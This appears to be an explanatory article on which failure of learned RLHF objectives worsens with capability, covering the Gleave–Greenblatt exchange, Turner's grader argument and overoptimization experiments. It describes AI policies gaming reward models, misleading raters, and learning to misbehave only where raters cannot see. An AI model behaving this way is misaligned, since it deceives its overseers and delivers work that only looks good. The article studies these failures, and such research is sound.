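# Which failure of learned objectives worsens as policies grow more capable

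## What are the two failures, and what would it mean for one to worsen?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI models, including the language models behind chatbots, on people's judgments of their outputs. People are too slow and expensive to judge every output, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which outputs people will prefer. They then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a learned objective because it learns what makes an output good from data rather than from written rules.

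A learned objective can fail in two ways. The model in training may find outputs that score highly but that no person would approve of, or outputs that people approve of but that are wrong or harmful. Both are forms of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure while failing its purpose. Researchers disagree about which failure worsens as models become more capable. They disagree partly about the facts and partly about the words "worsen" and "capable", which each have several meanings.

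### How RLHF works

The method took its modern form in work on simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- or two-second video clips and asked which showed the better behavior. About an hour of these answers was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to write a reward for by hand. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used a three-step procedure to apply the same idea to language models that summarize Reddit posts.

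First, a human rater reads a post and two summaries of it and picks the better summary. The published dataset contains about 65,000 such comparisons.

Second, a reward model learns to predict the raters' choices. It takes a post and a summary and returns one number, r. Its training assumes that the chance of a person preferring summary A to summary B depends only on the difference between their scores:

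P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If two outputs have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is 50%. That chance rises to 73% if the first scores one point higher, and to 88% if it scores two points higher. Training adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probability to the choices people made. A score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another output's score, as a prediction of which output the same raters would prefer.

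Third, reinforcement learning trains the policy, which is the model that writes the summaries, seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability. The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more likely. Repeated many thousands of times, this can carry the policy a long way from the model it started as, which researchers call the reference policy. They measure the distance with the KL divergence. Write π(y) for the probability that the trained policy gives to output y, and π₀(y) for the probability under the reference policy. For a given prompt,

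KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. In words: for each output, work out how many times likelier it has become, take the natural logarithm, and average the results, weighting each output by how often the policy now produces it. The unit is the nat. If the two policies agree exactly, the divergence is zero. If the reference policy chose evenly between two summaries and the trained policy picks the first 90% of the time, it is 0.37 nats. A policy that always gives one output, which the reference policy would have produced once in a thousand tries, has moved 6.9 nats.

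Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a KL penalty from the reward, so that the policy maximized r(y) − β · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ), where β sets the strength of the penalty. They added the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on, where that model's predictions are most reliable.

### Three quantities and two gaps

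To locate the failures, it helps to keep three quantities apart for any output: how good it really is by the standard the developers care about (W, for wanted), how well raters judge it (A, for approved), and what the reward model gives it (S, for scored). Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, use the same three. If all three are on one scale, the total error of the reward model splits in two:

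W − S = (W − A) + (A − S)

In the first failure, raters do not recognize what is wanted. In the second, the reward model does not correctly predict the raters' judgments. The resulting errors can cancel, so a small total error does not show that both are small.

In an invented example, a policy must summarize a forty-page inspection report on a bridge. The report finds corrosion in two cables and recommends keeping trucks off the bridge until engineers replace them.

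An unnatural adversarial output is one that the reward model scores very highly but that a person would at once recognize as gibberish or empty, such as a summary that reads "bridge bridge urgent cables??? reasonable inspection offer pls cables". Real cases look similar. When Stiennon and colleagues deliberately trained a policy too hard against one of their reward models, it summarized a post about a broken fridge as "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???", and it used nearly the same phrases for posts about gymnastics, roommates and passwords. Lambert notes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a policy may even repeat rare tokens (fragments of text) because a numerical quirk of the reward model rewards them.

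A second summary is fluent, has headings, and spends four paragraphs on inspection methods in technical language, but never mentions the trucks. The reward model scores it above a plain summary that does mention them, although a rater who knew the recommendation would not. This is a reward model error like the gibberish, even though the summary reads naturally, because in both cases the reward model mispredicts what people would prefer.

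*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured errors of this kind. The researchers rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or flattery of the user) and compared the verdicts of four reward models with the majority vote of three people. The models disagreed with the majority in 39% of cases on average, in more than half for jargon and vagueness, and in only about 15% for list formatting. These results show that a reward model can misjudge readable text, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary outputs, because the rewrites were designed to provoke such errors.

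The third summary is short and clear, states that the bridge is safe for all traffic, and cites page 31. A rater with five minutes turns to that page, reads that the road deck is sound, and approves. This is exploitation of human misjudgment. The reward model makes no prediction error, because a perfect model of the raters would also predict approval. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) separates the same two sources of error and illustrates this one with a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that only appeared to grasp a ball.

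A developer can tell the two failures apart by showing the bad output to a careful rater. If the rater rejects it, the reward model doesn't match the raters' judgment. If the rater approves it, the raters' judgment is at fault. "Careful" here means attentive within the time and with the materials that the rating job allows. With a whole afternoon and an engineering degree, the rater of the third summary could easily catch the mistake. The boundary between the two failures therefore depends on working conditions, and a developer who pays for slower and better rating changes what counts as human misjudgment.

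The test matters because a developer can also use it to predict what more feedback will do. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting fresh comparisons during training kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. That works when raters reject the bad outputs, because training on their rejections improves the reward model. If raters approve of the bad outputs, fresh comparisons train the reward model to reproduce their mistake more accurately. Treating raters as noisy doesn't help either. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which covers slips of attention but not a mistake that most raters share.

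*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the gap W − S without dividing it. It sorts cases by what the policy exploits: surface features of the text, shortcuts in reasoning, the evaluator, or the environment in which the evaluation runs. Wordiness counts as a surface feature whether or not raters also like it. This may be a sensible way to trace how exploitation escalates, but it cannot show which of the two failures is growing, because wordiness can belong to either.

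### Length bias can fall on either side

Many reward models favor long answers. This may be because they predict people's judgments poorly, or because they accurately predict people who are too easily impressed by length.

Stiennon and colleagues have data that bear on both. They asked raters to make small edits that improved a summary, then checked whether their larger reward model and a separate group of people preferred the edited version. Across all edits the reward model did so 82.8% of the time and the people 84.1%, which is almost no difference. For edits that made the summary shorter, the reward model's figure fell to 62.6% and the people's to 76.4%. Most of the drop is the reward model's own. But people also accepted shorter improvements less readily, which is what one would expect if raters have a milder form of the same bias. (It could also be that the shortening edits were less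 clearly improvements.)

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) provides better evidence about people. In its experiment, participants judged how likely a language model's answer was to be right. Longer explanations made them more confident without making them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. RLHF raters choose between outputs instead of rating their confidence, so the result only partly applies to them. Still, a rater with this weakness would prefer padded answers, and a reward model that accurately predicted the rater's preferences would score those answers higher.

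*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that state-of-the-art reward models can also overcorrect and penalize wordy answers. Correcting for length may also push the policy toward some other weakness. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty on length. Its answers became shorter, but they also expressed more confidence and were less often correct on open-ended factual questions. Neither the added confidence nor the loss of accuracy appeared without the penalty. The 2024 experiment found that confident wording, too, raises people's trust in an answer. The length penalty may therefore have moved the policy from a feature that reward models overvalue to one that raters overvalue, though Lamparth and colleagues did not have raters judge the outputs.

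The design of a test for length bias determines which kind it can find. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test set of real comparisons in which people preferred the shorter or less formatted answer. A reward model fails a comparison when it picks the other answer. Because this test treats the human choice as correct, it cannot detect cases where people were wrong.

### What "worsen" and "more capable" can mean

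Suppose a policy writes a thousand summaries of inspection reports. Fifty are gibberish and five mislead the rater about safety. A more capable policy writes another thousand, of which five are gibberish and ten mislead the rater about safety. Has reward hacking become worse?

By frequency it has improved, from 55 bad summaries to 15. Frequency is the easiest sense of "worsening" to measure, but also the most likely to lead to a false comparison, because it counts a garbled summary and an open bridge as one failure each.

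A failure can also worsen by reducing quality more, which is usually measured with two scores. Gao and colleagues use a large reward model in place of human raters. This model provides the gold score, and the policy optimizes a proxy score from a smaller reward model trained on the large model's choices. Overoptimization is training past the point where the gold score starts to fall while the proxy score keeps rising, and the gap between the two scores measures how much quality is missing. This design treats the gold score as the truth by definition, so it cannot capture human misjudgment, as Gao and colleagues point out.

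The harm a failure causes is separate from the quality it loses. Wen and colleagues argue that fooling only the reward model is the less harmful failure, because people who recognize a bad output can refuse to use it. This argument relies on someone reading the output before anything depends on it, so it holds less well for a policy that acts without review.

Finally, a failure may become harder to detect. Raters by definition miss exploitation of human misjudgment, so the fact that it is harder to spot than gibberish is not evidence of a trend. A trend would mean that checkers take longer to expose misleading summaries from a more capable policy than from a weaker one.

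"More capable" also needs defining. It may mean a larger model, with more parameters and more knowledge from its original training. It may mean more training against the reward, which researchers usually track by the KL divergence. Or it may mean more search, as in best-of-n sampling, where a developer leaves the policy unchanged, draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the reference policy is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 nats for a thousand samples and 10 for sixty thousand. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar effect, and they warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods. A small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal while adding little KL divergence.

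The last sense is better knowledge of the evaluator. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a 2023 essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a range of such knowledge, from a general idea of how evaluators work, to the ability to query one, to full access to its internal parameters. The essay adds that the adversary may simply be the training algorithm. In RLHF, that algorithm receives a score for every output it tries, so it can find a weakness in the reward model even if the policy has no representation of that model. A policy with such a representation could exploit an evaluator it had never trained against.

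Claims about the trend often conflate these senses. Wang and colleagues try to explain why reward hacking gets worse "as models get smarter" by appealing to model scale, optimization pressure and models' ability to reason about their own evaluation. All of these may matter, but an experiment that varies only one of them provides little evidence about the others.

On one view, the first failure becomes less common because better reward models, fresh human comparisons and limits on drift from the reference policy leave fewer high-scoring outputs that people would reject. Exploitation of human misjudgment becomes more common instead, because a more capable policy can make errors that raters cannot catch and, in the extreme case, deceive them.

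*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* defends the opposing view, that learned evaluators are likely to stay vulnerable to attack even as AI systems become more generally capable. A stronger optimizer searches more widely, so it keeps finding new outputs that the reward model gets wrong, however well that model predicts people's choices in ordinary cases.

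## Why do researchers expect opposite trends?

Adam Gleave, the chief executive of FAR.AI, wrote *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* in March 2023. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, replied that a vulnerable reward model makes RLHF less efficient but not unsafe. They came to agree more over a long exchange, which makes their remaining disagreement fairly easy to identify.

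Gleave starts by observing that most plans for making AI safe have a main system that does the work and helper systems that train or check it. In RLHF, the policy is the main system and the reward model is the helper. If every reward model has errors that enough searching can find, and greater capability does not remove those errors, a policy that trains for long enough will exploit them.

The risk depends on how well the main system can exploit the helper and how much it gains by doing so. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates both for several methods. It rates RLHF medium for ability, high for incentive and high for overall risk. It gives imitation learning, in which a model copies human examples, a low to medium risk rating because the model gains nothing by fooling anyone, but the model's performance also stops at roughly human level. The ratings are subjective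 and assume that the helper has errors that the main system can find.

Image recognition has the longest record on that point. Researchers showed in 2013 that tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it. Almost a decade later, one of the best defenses could guarantee the right answer on 77.8% of the pictures in a standard test if the attacker made only very small changes. The best ordinary classifier got 91.0% of the unaltered pictures right. When the attacker could make changes three times as large, which people still could not see, the guarantee covered 54.6% of the pictures, less than AlexNet, a network from 2012, had scored on unaltered ones.

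Like those classifiers, a system at or above human level can have exploitable weaknesses. Gleave and his collaborators tested this on Go, where programs far surpass people and are designed to withstand an opponent. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that programs trained to attack KataGo, a leading Go program, won more than 97% of their games against it, using less than 14% of the computing power that went into training KataGo. Human amateurs could beat the attackers, according to Scientific American, but the attackers had learned to lure KataGo into serious blunders. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes the trick as simple enough for people to understand, and human experts have used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help. Further training against the attack did not remove the core weakness.

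This is good evidence that a system can be superhuman on average and still fail badly against an adversary. It is weaker evidence about RLHF, because the attackers trained against a fixed opponent, whereas developers can retrain a reward model as soon as raters notice a problem.

Gleave put the chance that researchers would solve the problem before AI transforms society at 20%, that they would solve it afterward at 45%, and that they never would at 35%. "Solve" here means only that nobody can in practice exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. He accepted that greater capability often improves robustness, as general pretraining does for image classifiers. But he claims that robustness lags behind capability, and in RLHF the policy gains from every gap that remains.

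### The price of a fragile reward model

Greenblatt's reply can be set out in steps:

1. A reward model has to be right about the outputs that the current policy produces. It can be wrong about everything else.
2. When the policy finds an exploit, the exploit appears in its outputs. Raters see those outputs and reject them, and the next version of the reward model learns from the rejections.
3. Developers release the policy and not the reward model, so what matters is where the feedback has steered the policy by the end.
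4. A fragile reward model therefore costs extra labels (human judgments of outputs), because raters have to keep correcting it. It does not make the final policy unsafe.

In the bridge example, the gibberish summary would score well only until raters saw the next batch of outputs. Each round of labels makes it safe to train a little further, and the KL penalty also helps.

The argument turns a question about security into one about sample efficiency, or how much a model learns from each label. Greenblatt then adds the empirical premise that larger models learn more from fewer labels. If so, fragility should do less harm as models grow, and the first failure should become less severe.

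Gleave agreed that for ordinary RLHF with regular fresh labels, the problem is sample efficiency. He thought that at worst the policy would move from one exploit to the next and never become useful, which would probably not be dangerous. But he disputed how many labels the repairs would take.

The number of corrections a reward model needs may depend heavily on how broadly it generalizes from each one. Suppose it overrates text with any of twenty features, such as a repeated word or a misplaced quotation mark, and the policy can combine them freely. If the reward model learns from one rejection that a feature is bad wherever it appears, twenty rejections are enough. If each rejection corrects only the exact combination that the rater saw, raters must work through about a million combinations. The number of rejections needed grows in proportion to the number of features in the first case,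 but doubles with every added feature in the second. Gleave thought that robust and fragile reward models might differ in this way. A reward model that needed a rejection for every combination would be pointless, since people might as well score the policy's outputs themselves.

Gleave did not measure which drawback applies. His evidence came from adversarial training, in which developers attack a model, add the successful attacks to its training data with the right answers, and repeat. This makes models harder to fool, but Go-playing systems and language models trained this way have remained vulnerable. RLHF with fresh labels does something similar without being designed to, and Gleave saw no reason to expect it to work better than adversarial training.

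Greenblatt answers that these tests set too high a standard. They check whether any attack succeeds, while RLHF needs a reward model that is mostly right about one policy for a short time. This difference considerably weakens the comparison with KataGo. Gleave replied that reward models fall short of even the lower standard. Developers who collect fresh labels still find reward models that give high scores to gibberish, and they have to penalize drift to keep the policy from producing it.

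Later work from FAR.AI partly supports both sides. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024) tested language models of different sizes as classifiers, on tasks such as detecting spam and judging whether a film review is favorable. An attacker added text to the end of each input to make the model mislabel it. Size alone improved robustness only a little, but with adversarial training, larger models became clearly more robust. If fresh human labels work like adversarial training, this favors Greenblatt, because large reward models would benefit a lot from them. It also means that a developer who enlarges the reward model but stops collecting labels should expect little gain in robustness. These tests used classifiers, though, not reward models, and tests on reward models come later.

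Greenblatt suggested that training without a separate reward model might avoid the problem. Direct preference optimization, a method from 2023, trains the policy directly on human comparisons, so there is no separate reward model to exploit. Gleave suspected that this hides the problem. The method is derived from the same objective as RLHF, so the policy may contain an implicit reward model with the same errors. He was not certain of this and suggested measuring overoptimization in direct preference optimization, as Gao and colleagues had done for ordinary RLHF.

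### Will the trend continue when people can't keep up?

RLHF was a commercial success by 2023, and it seemed to work better on larger models. Greenblatt argued that one should expect this trend to continue unless there is a specific reason for it to stop. Gleave objected that the same reasoning would imply that nobody needs to worry about AI safety at all, because models had been getting better behaved. Greenblatt answered that there is a specific reason to distrust the trend for AI takeover, but that he knew of none for label costs.

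Gleave suggested one reason that more capable policies might exploit their reward models more. He argued that RLHF needs little human feedback because it mostly brings out abilities that a model already has from reading human text. A few thousand comparisons can teach a model which of its existing styles to use. But to perform a task much better than any person whose work it has read, a policy must learn something new through reinforcement learning, which takes far more training steps. People cannot label fast enough to cover those steps, so the reward model has to supply most of the feedback alone, and the policy exploits it between human corrections.

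Whether this reason holds depends on whether labels can keep up with exploits and how much superhuman ability a model gains from predicting text. The exchange left both questions open. Greenblatt pointed out that developers can collect labels throughout training, and do. Gleave expected exploits to arrive faster than the labels, and noted that developers find the collection troublesome and do as little of it as they can. Another reply was that predicting text well may require a model to become more capable than the people who wrote it. In that case, much of the superhuman ability would already be there, and a modest number of labels could still bring it out.

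Raters cannot correct a proof or a large program that they cannot follow. For such tasks, researchers have proposed scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge work that they could not judge alone. Greenblatt thought his argument also applied to scalable oversight. Gleave thought this might be their most interesting disagreement, because the helpers are learned systems too, and neither the helper nor the person will correct an output that fools them both. But he thought Greenblatt's position could still hold if the evaluator learned to answer "I don't know" to suspicious outputs, which is probably easier than judging them all correctly.

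Greenblatt's case is strong when people can judge the output. But the two failures are hard to distinguish when people can't, because they don't reject the output whether the error is in the reward model or in their own judgment.

### Are these failures harmless?

The view that the second failure is the one to fear also relies on the claim that the first does little harm. Even weak models can stumble on gibberish that scores well, so such exploits should appear early. They are easy to see and make a product worse, so companies have a commercial reason to remove them. Any that remain reduce quality, which is unfortunate but not dangerous. Greenblatt even reserved the term "reward hacking" for outputs that fool people, and called the other failure poor sample efficiency.

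These reassurances don't apply to a policy that fools its raters. Greenblatt accepted that RLHF needs raters who can withstand attempts to fool them, and treated this as a separate problem.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a former leader of a team at OpenAI suggests a similar order of work. He argues that researchers can make little progress on harder alignment problems until they have implemented basic solutions. On this view, exploits of the reward model are among the basic problems and should be solved as early as possible.

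Gleave saw no particular reason to rank fooling people above fooling the reward model, and his main worry links the two. If a flawed reward model rewards bad behavior for a while, training strengthens whatever part of the policy produces it. When raters later notice and penalize the behavior, the policy may stop, or it may learn to behave badly only where they won't notice. In the second case, learning to fool the reward model has helped the policy learn to fool people, and the number of visible exploits will fall while the problem gets worse.

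Greenblatt doubted that occasional training on a changing series of exploits would much affect a policy's general behavior. Neither he nor Gleave had experimental evidence, and Gleave later said he could see it going either way. As a precaution, Gleave suggested that developers could train a policy against the current reward model, have people label the results, return the policy to its earlier state, and train it again with the corrected reward model, repeating this until the raters approve. The policy would then keep nothing from the rounds that rewarded its exploits. The extra labeling and computation would show how much work the reward model's fragility adds.

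### Agents that aim at the grade

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, made a more general argument in 2022. He considered an agent that proposes plans and a grader that evaluates them. The grader might be a reward model, a person, or the agent's own prediction of what a person would think. If the agent aims to find the plan with the highest grade, and some plans get much higher grades than they deserve, then the agent has a reason to look for those plans. Greater intelligence makes it better at finding them.

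Turner illustrated this with two schoolchildren, one who wants to work hard and one who wants to do whatever his mother would evaluate as working hard. They behave alike at first, but as the second child comes to understand his mother better, he notices odd weaknesses in her judgment and starts to exploit them. For example, she has a crush on the gym teacher, so she rates time spent near the teacher highly. The first child has no reason to look for such weaknesses, since finding them wouldn't get any work done. Turner was about 95% confident that developers would fail to train a grader that could withstand an agent as intelligent as the grader, and about 90% confident that they would fail even if the grader were reasonably smarter than the agent.

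The part of the argument about search is an example of the optimizer's curse, where whoever picks the option with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. Suppose each plan's grade is its true value plus an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An agent that takes the best-graded of ten plans gets one whose grade is, on average, 1.1 points too high. With a million plans, the average excess is 3.4 points. But the average true value of the chosen plan also rises, from 1.1 to 3.4, so more search still produces better plans even though their grades are less accurate.

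The result changes if a few errors are enormous. Suppose one plan in a million is worthless but gets a grade of 100. An agent that considers ten plans will find one of these about once in a hundred thousand attempts. An agent that considers a million will find at least one 63% of the time, and will then choose it. The number of possible plans also grows exponentially with their length. With ten possible actions at each step, there are a million six-step plans and a trillion twelve-step plans. Turner's conclusion therefore requires a grader whose errors are large enough to rank a bad plan above every good one, and an agent that searches widely enough to find such a plan.

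Critics disputed the assumption about search. A person planning a trip to the store compares two or three ordinary options and doesn't rank every possible sequence of movements. A language model that samples an essay in praise of a company will usually produce a reasonable one, while a search through all possible texts for the one the model rates most probable may well return the word "good" six hundred times. Turner agreed and recommended that nobody build agents that search over all plans. Some of his critics replied that an agent that searches harder will outcompete one that searches less, so developers may not be able to follow this advice. They added that people fall into cults and crazy ideologies despite searching very little, which suggests that harmful ideas are not so rare.

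Another objection was that the alternative, giving an agent the right goal directly, has a similar problem. The developer will make some mistakes, so the agent will pursue a slightly wrong goal. From the developer's point of view, it will find the cases where that goal differs from the intended one, just as Turner's agent finds its grader's errors. Turner's defenders answered that an agent with a slightly wrong goal has no reason to look for those cases, whereas an agent that wants high grades does. This is a fair distinction between motives, but it is less reassuring about results, because an agent may do great harm in pursuit of a wrong goal without ever looking for the mistake in it.

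Critics also noted that evaluators can defend themselves. Grantmakers receive many misleading proposals, and they respond by checking more carefully rather than giving up on grantmaking. An evaluator could also refuse to grade a plan that it can't safely assess. Turner thought that unless such defenses were perfect, they would fail against a much more capable agent.

For RLHF, the most important limit on Turner's argument is his own distinction between an agent that tries to maximize a grade and an agent that was trained with one. The robot that Christiano and colleagues trained may simply do backflips, with no representation of the people whose feedback shaped its behavior and no goal of pleasing them. Turner's argument therefore does not show that an ordinary RLHF policy looks for errors in its reward model.

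Turner's argument is still relevant to RLHF in two ways. A policy that understands its situation might start aiming for a high score, and the argument would then apply in full. A search can also happen outside the policy, as in best-of-n sampling, whatever the policy is trying to do. Reinforcement learning also favors outputs that scored well, though it can reach only those the policy sometimes produces. We can't tell from Turner's argument which failure will grow faster, because his grader could be either a person or a reward model.

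### Where the predictions differ

Both sides expect a policy to find exploits if it trains for a long time against a reward model that never changes, and Greenblatt conceded this for any fixed reward model under enough optimization pressure. Experiments of this kind therefore cannot distinguish between the two views. Their predictions differ once people correct the reward model or can no longer judge the policy's outputs.

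1. If the fading view is right, larger models will need fewer labels to keep the gold score from falling. Gleave expects this on tasks that the model could already do, but expects the number to rise steeply where reinforcement learning has to teach a new ability.

2. After raters reject an exploit and the reward model learns from it, the next exploit should be harder to find and do less damage, according to Greenblatt. If each repair fixes only the case that the raters saw, equally bad exploits will keep turning up at about the same rate.

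3. If the first failure is fading, more capable policies will produce fewer high-scoring bad outputs that careful raters reject. If the second is growing, they will produce more that the raters approve. These are separate measurements, and both failures could grow.

4. Making a reward model larger without collecting labels on the policy's new outputs should help very little if the second view is right. The first view doesn't require it to help much either, since it relies on fresh labels, but it does predict that large reward models will gain more from each new label than small ones.

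5. A policy that has earned reward for an exploit, and then been penalized for it, should drop the behavior if Greenblatt is right that such episodes are mostly harmless. Gleave's worry is that it will sometimes continue where the raters cannot see it. To test this, researchers would need a way to check the policy's behavior that played no part in its training.

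## Does a larger policy exploit the same reward model more?

In experiments so far with learned reward models, larger policies have tended to produce better outputs and have usually overoptimized a fixed reward model about as much as smaller ones. But when researchers trained story-writing policies with a judge that reasoned before deciding, the largest policy began to decline much earlier than the others. And some agents trained on hand-written rewards behaved well up to a certain network size, above which they abruptly began to exploit the reward.

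These experiments leave out the fresh labels that Greenblatt's argument relies on, so they test only what happens when the policy grows and its reward model doesn't improve.

### Two policies and a stand-in for raters

Measuring how quality changes over the course of training takes a great many human judgments, so Gao and colleagues studied overoptimization with a large reward model in place of raters. They always counted whichever of two answers this 6-billion-parameter "gold" model scored higher as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, each on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized policies against the proxies, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold score as the policies moved away from the reference policy.

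Two formulas describe the results. Let R be the gold score, counted from the reference policy's average and measured in standard deviations, and let d be the square root of the KL divergence. Then

Best-of-n sampling: R = d · (a − b · d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b · ln d)

The numbers a and b come from fitting the curves to the data, and each method has its own pair. With a larger a, the gold score climbs faster at first, and with a larger b, it levels off and falls sooner.

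Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.25 for best-of-n sampling. The gold score peaks at 4 nats, or about 150 samples per prompt, where the chosen answers are on average one standard deviation better than the reference policy's. At 9 nats, or about 22,000 samples, the gain has shrunk to 0.75 standard deviations, and at 16 nats it is zero. For any values of a and b, the best-of-n curve returns to zero at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and the reinforcement learning curve at about 7.4 times.

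Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying different functional forms. They chose the first after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. The second can't be right very close to the reference policy, where its slope becomes infinite.

Simple noise in the proxy can't explain why the gold score falls. If the proxy's errors were independent and normally distributed, as in the earlier example of an agent choosing among graded plans, the gold score would rise less than the proxy score, but it would keep rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to favor length and then give high scores to answers that are far too long.

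To test the effect of policy size, Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same small proxy. The two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from training. It also had a lower KL divergence from the reference policy after the same number of training steps. A second comparison, with a much larger proxy, gave similar results.

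The researchers suggest that RLHF may mostly reweight outputs that the reference policy already produces. If so, a larger policy would start with a better model of how people write good answers but would put no more pressure on the reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) later derived a theoretical result consistent with this, an upper limit on improvement that depends on the KL divergence and the amount of preference data but not on policy size.

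Still, two policies from the GPT-3 generation are weak evidence for a trend. Gao and colleagues also warned that their models were not capable enough to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and that their curves might not hold for models that could.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether the KL penalty steers a policy away from the proxy's errors. Policies trained with the penalty had the same gold score as unpenalized policies at the same KL divergence, which suggests that it doesn't. The penalty only made a policy stop moving sooner, much as ending the training early would have done. At a given KL divergence, the penalized policies had higher proxy scores, so the gap between proxy and gold was wider. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

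### Judges that reason and judges that don't

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested a wider range of policies on creative writing, which has no answer key. Their reward models were judges, language models that read two stories and write down which is better. Some judges answered immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first.

The gold model was a judge with 32 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. On 1,000 other pairs, its verdicts matched the votes 79% of the time. It then labeled about 21,800 pairs, which the researchers used to train smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the answer-only judges to imitate the labels, and the reasoning judges with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts.

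The policies had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and were trained with online direct preference optimization. For each prompt, the policy wrote two stories, the judge picked one, and training made stories like the winner more likely and stories like the loser less likely. Every ten steps, the researchers used the gold model's comparisons to rate the policy on the Elo scale. A policy with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of comparisons.

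With a 4-billion-parameter judge that answered immediately, larger policies reached higher gold ratings. With a reasoning judge of the same size, the largest policy again reached the highest gold rating, but it peaked around step 130 of about 460 and then declined. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and the two smaller ones peaked near the end of training.

The decline looks like overoptimization. Between steps 320 and 460, the 4-billion-parameter policy's rating from its own reasoning judge rose from 1808 to 1972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. With that drop, the gold model would rate a story from step 320 above one from step 460 about 85% of the time.

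The choice of judge also mattered more as the policies grew. For the smallest policy, the peak was 35 points higher with the reasoning judge than with the answer-only judge, which could be chance. For the next three sizes, the peak was higher with the answer-only judge, by 113, 135 and 302 points. This is the best evidence from these experiments that a larger policy can exploit the same learned reward model more. But Raychev and colleagues ran each combination only once and didn't establish what caused the decline.

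At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the answer-only judges did on pairs of stories written by people. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the answer-only judge reached a higher peak. The same reversal appeared within one reasoning judge's training. Its accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 steps to 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version was better for training a policy.

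Part of the explanation may be that the accuracy test used human stories, while the judge compared stories from a policy that kept changing. Accuracy also counts all errors equally, but two judges with the same error rate can push a policy in different directions during training if they err on different pairs. The two kinds of judge had also been trained differently, so the experiment can't show that reasoning itself was the problem.

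Using a larger judge generally helped, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, the best answer-only judge was the largest, with 14 billion parameters. But among reasoning judges, the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

Raychev and colleagues also varied β, which in direct preference optimization sets how closely training holds the policy to its reference policy. They tried five values between 0.1 and 0.002 with an answer-only judge. The policy's peak gold rating rose from 357 at the tightest setting to 1122 at the loosest, with one small reversal in between. If a tight setting works like early stopping, as Gao and colleagues found for the KL penalty, the policies trained under tight settings probably stopped well short of their peak. The result doesn't show that loosening is safe in general, because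 policies trained with an answer-only judge mostly kept improving. A loose setting with a reasoning judge could produce quite different results.

All these ratings depend on a gold model that may be biased. It was an answer-only judge from the same Qwen3 family as the others, so it may have favored policies trained by similar judges. When the researchers asked a much larger Qwen3 model to compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the answer-only side's story 42 times, barely more than half. In one of the runs that the gold model rated highly, 94% of the policy's stories began with the same line. This repetition might not bother a reader until they had read several of the stories.

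### Other judges, other sizes

Two further experiments used ready-made language models as judges. In both, the quality of the judge mattered more than the size of the policy.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions. Each question came with a checklist of what a good answer should contain, and a fairly weak model, GPT-4o-mini, gave credit for each item it judged the answer to satisfy. Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted how many of the policy's newly gained credits a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected.

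The larger policies satisfied the panel more often overall, but false credits made up a growing share of new gains at about the same rate for all three policies. That share began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points during training. When the researchers replaced the weak judge with a much better one for the 7-billion-parameter policy, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

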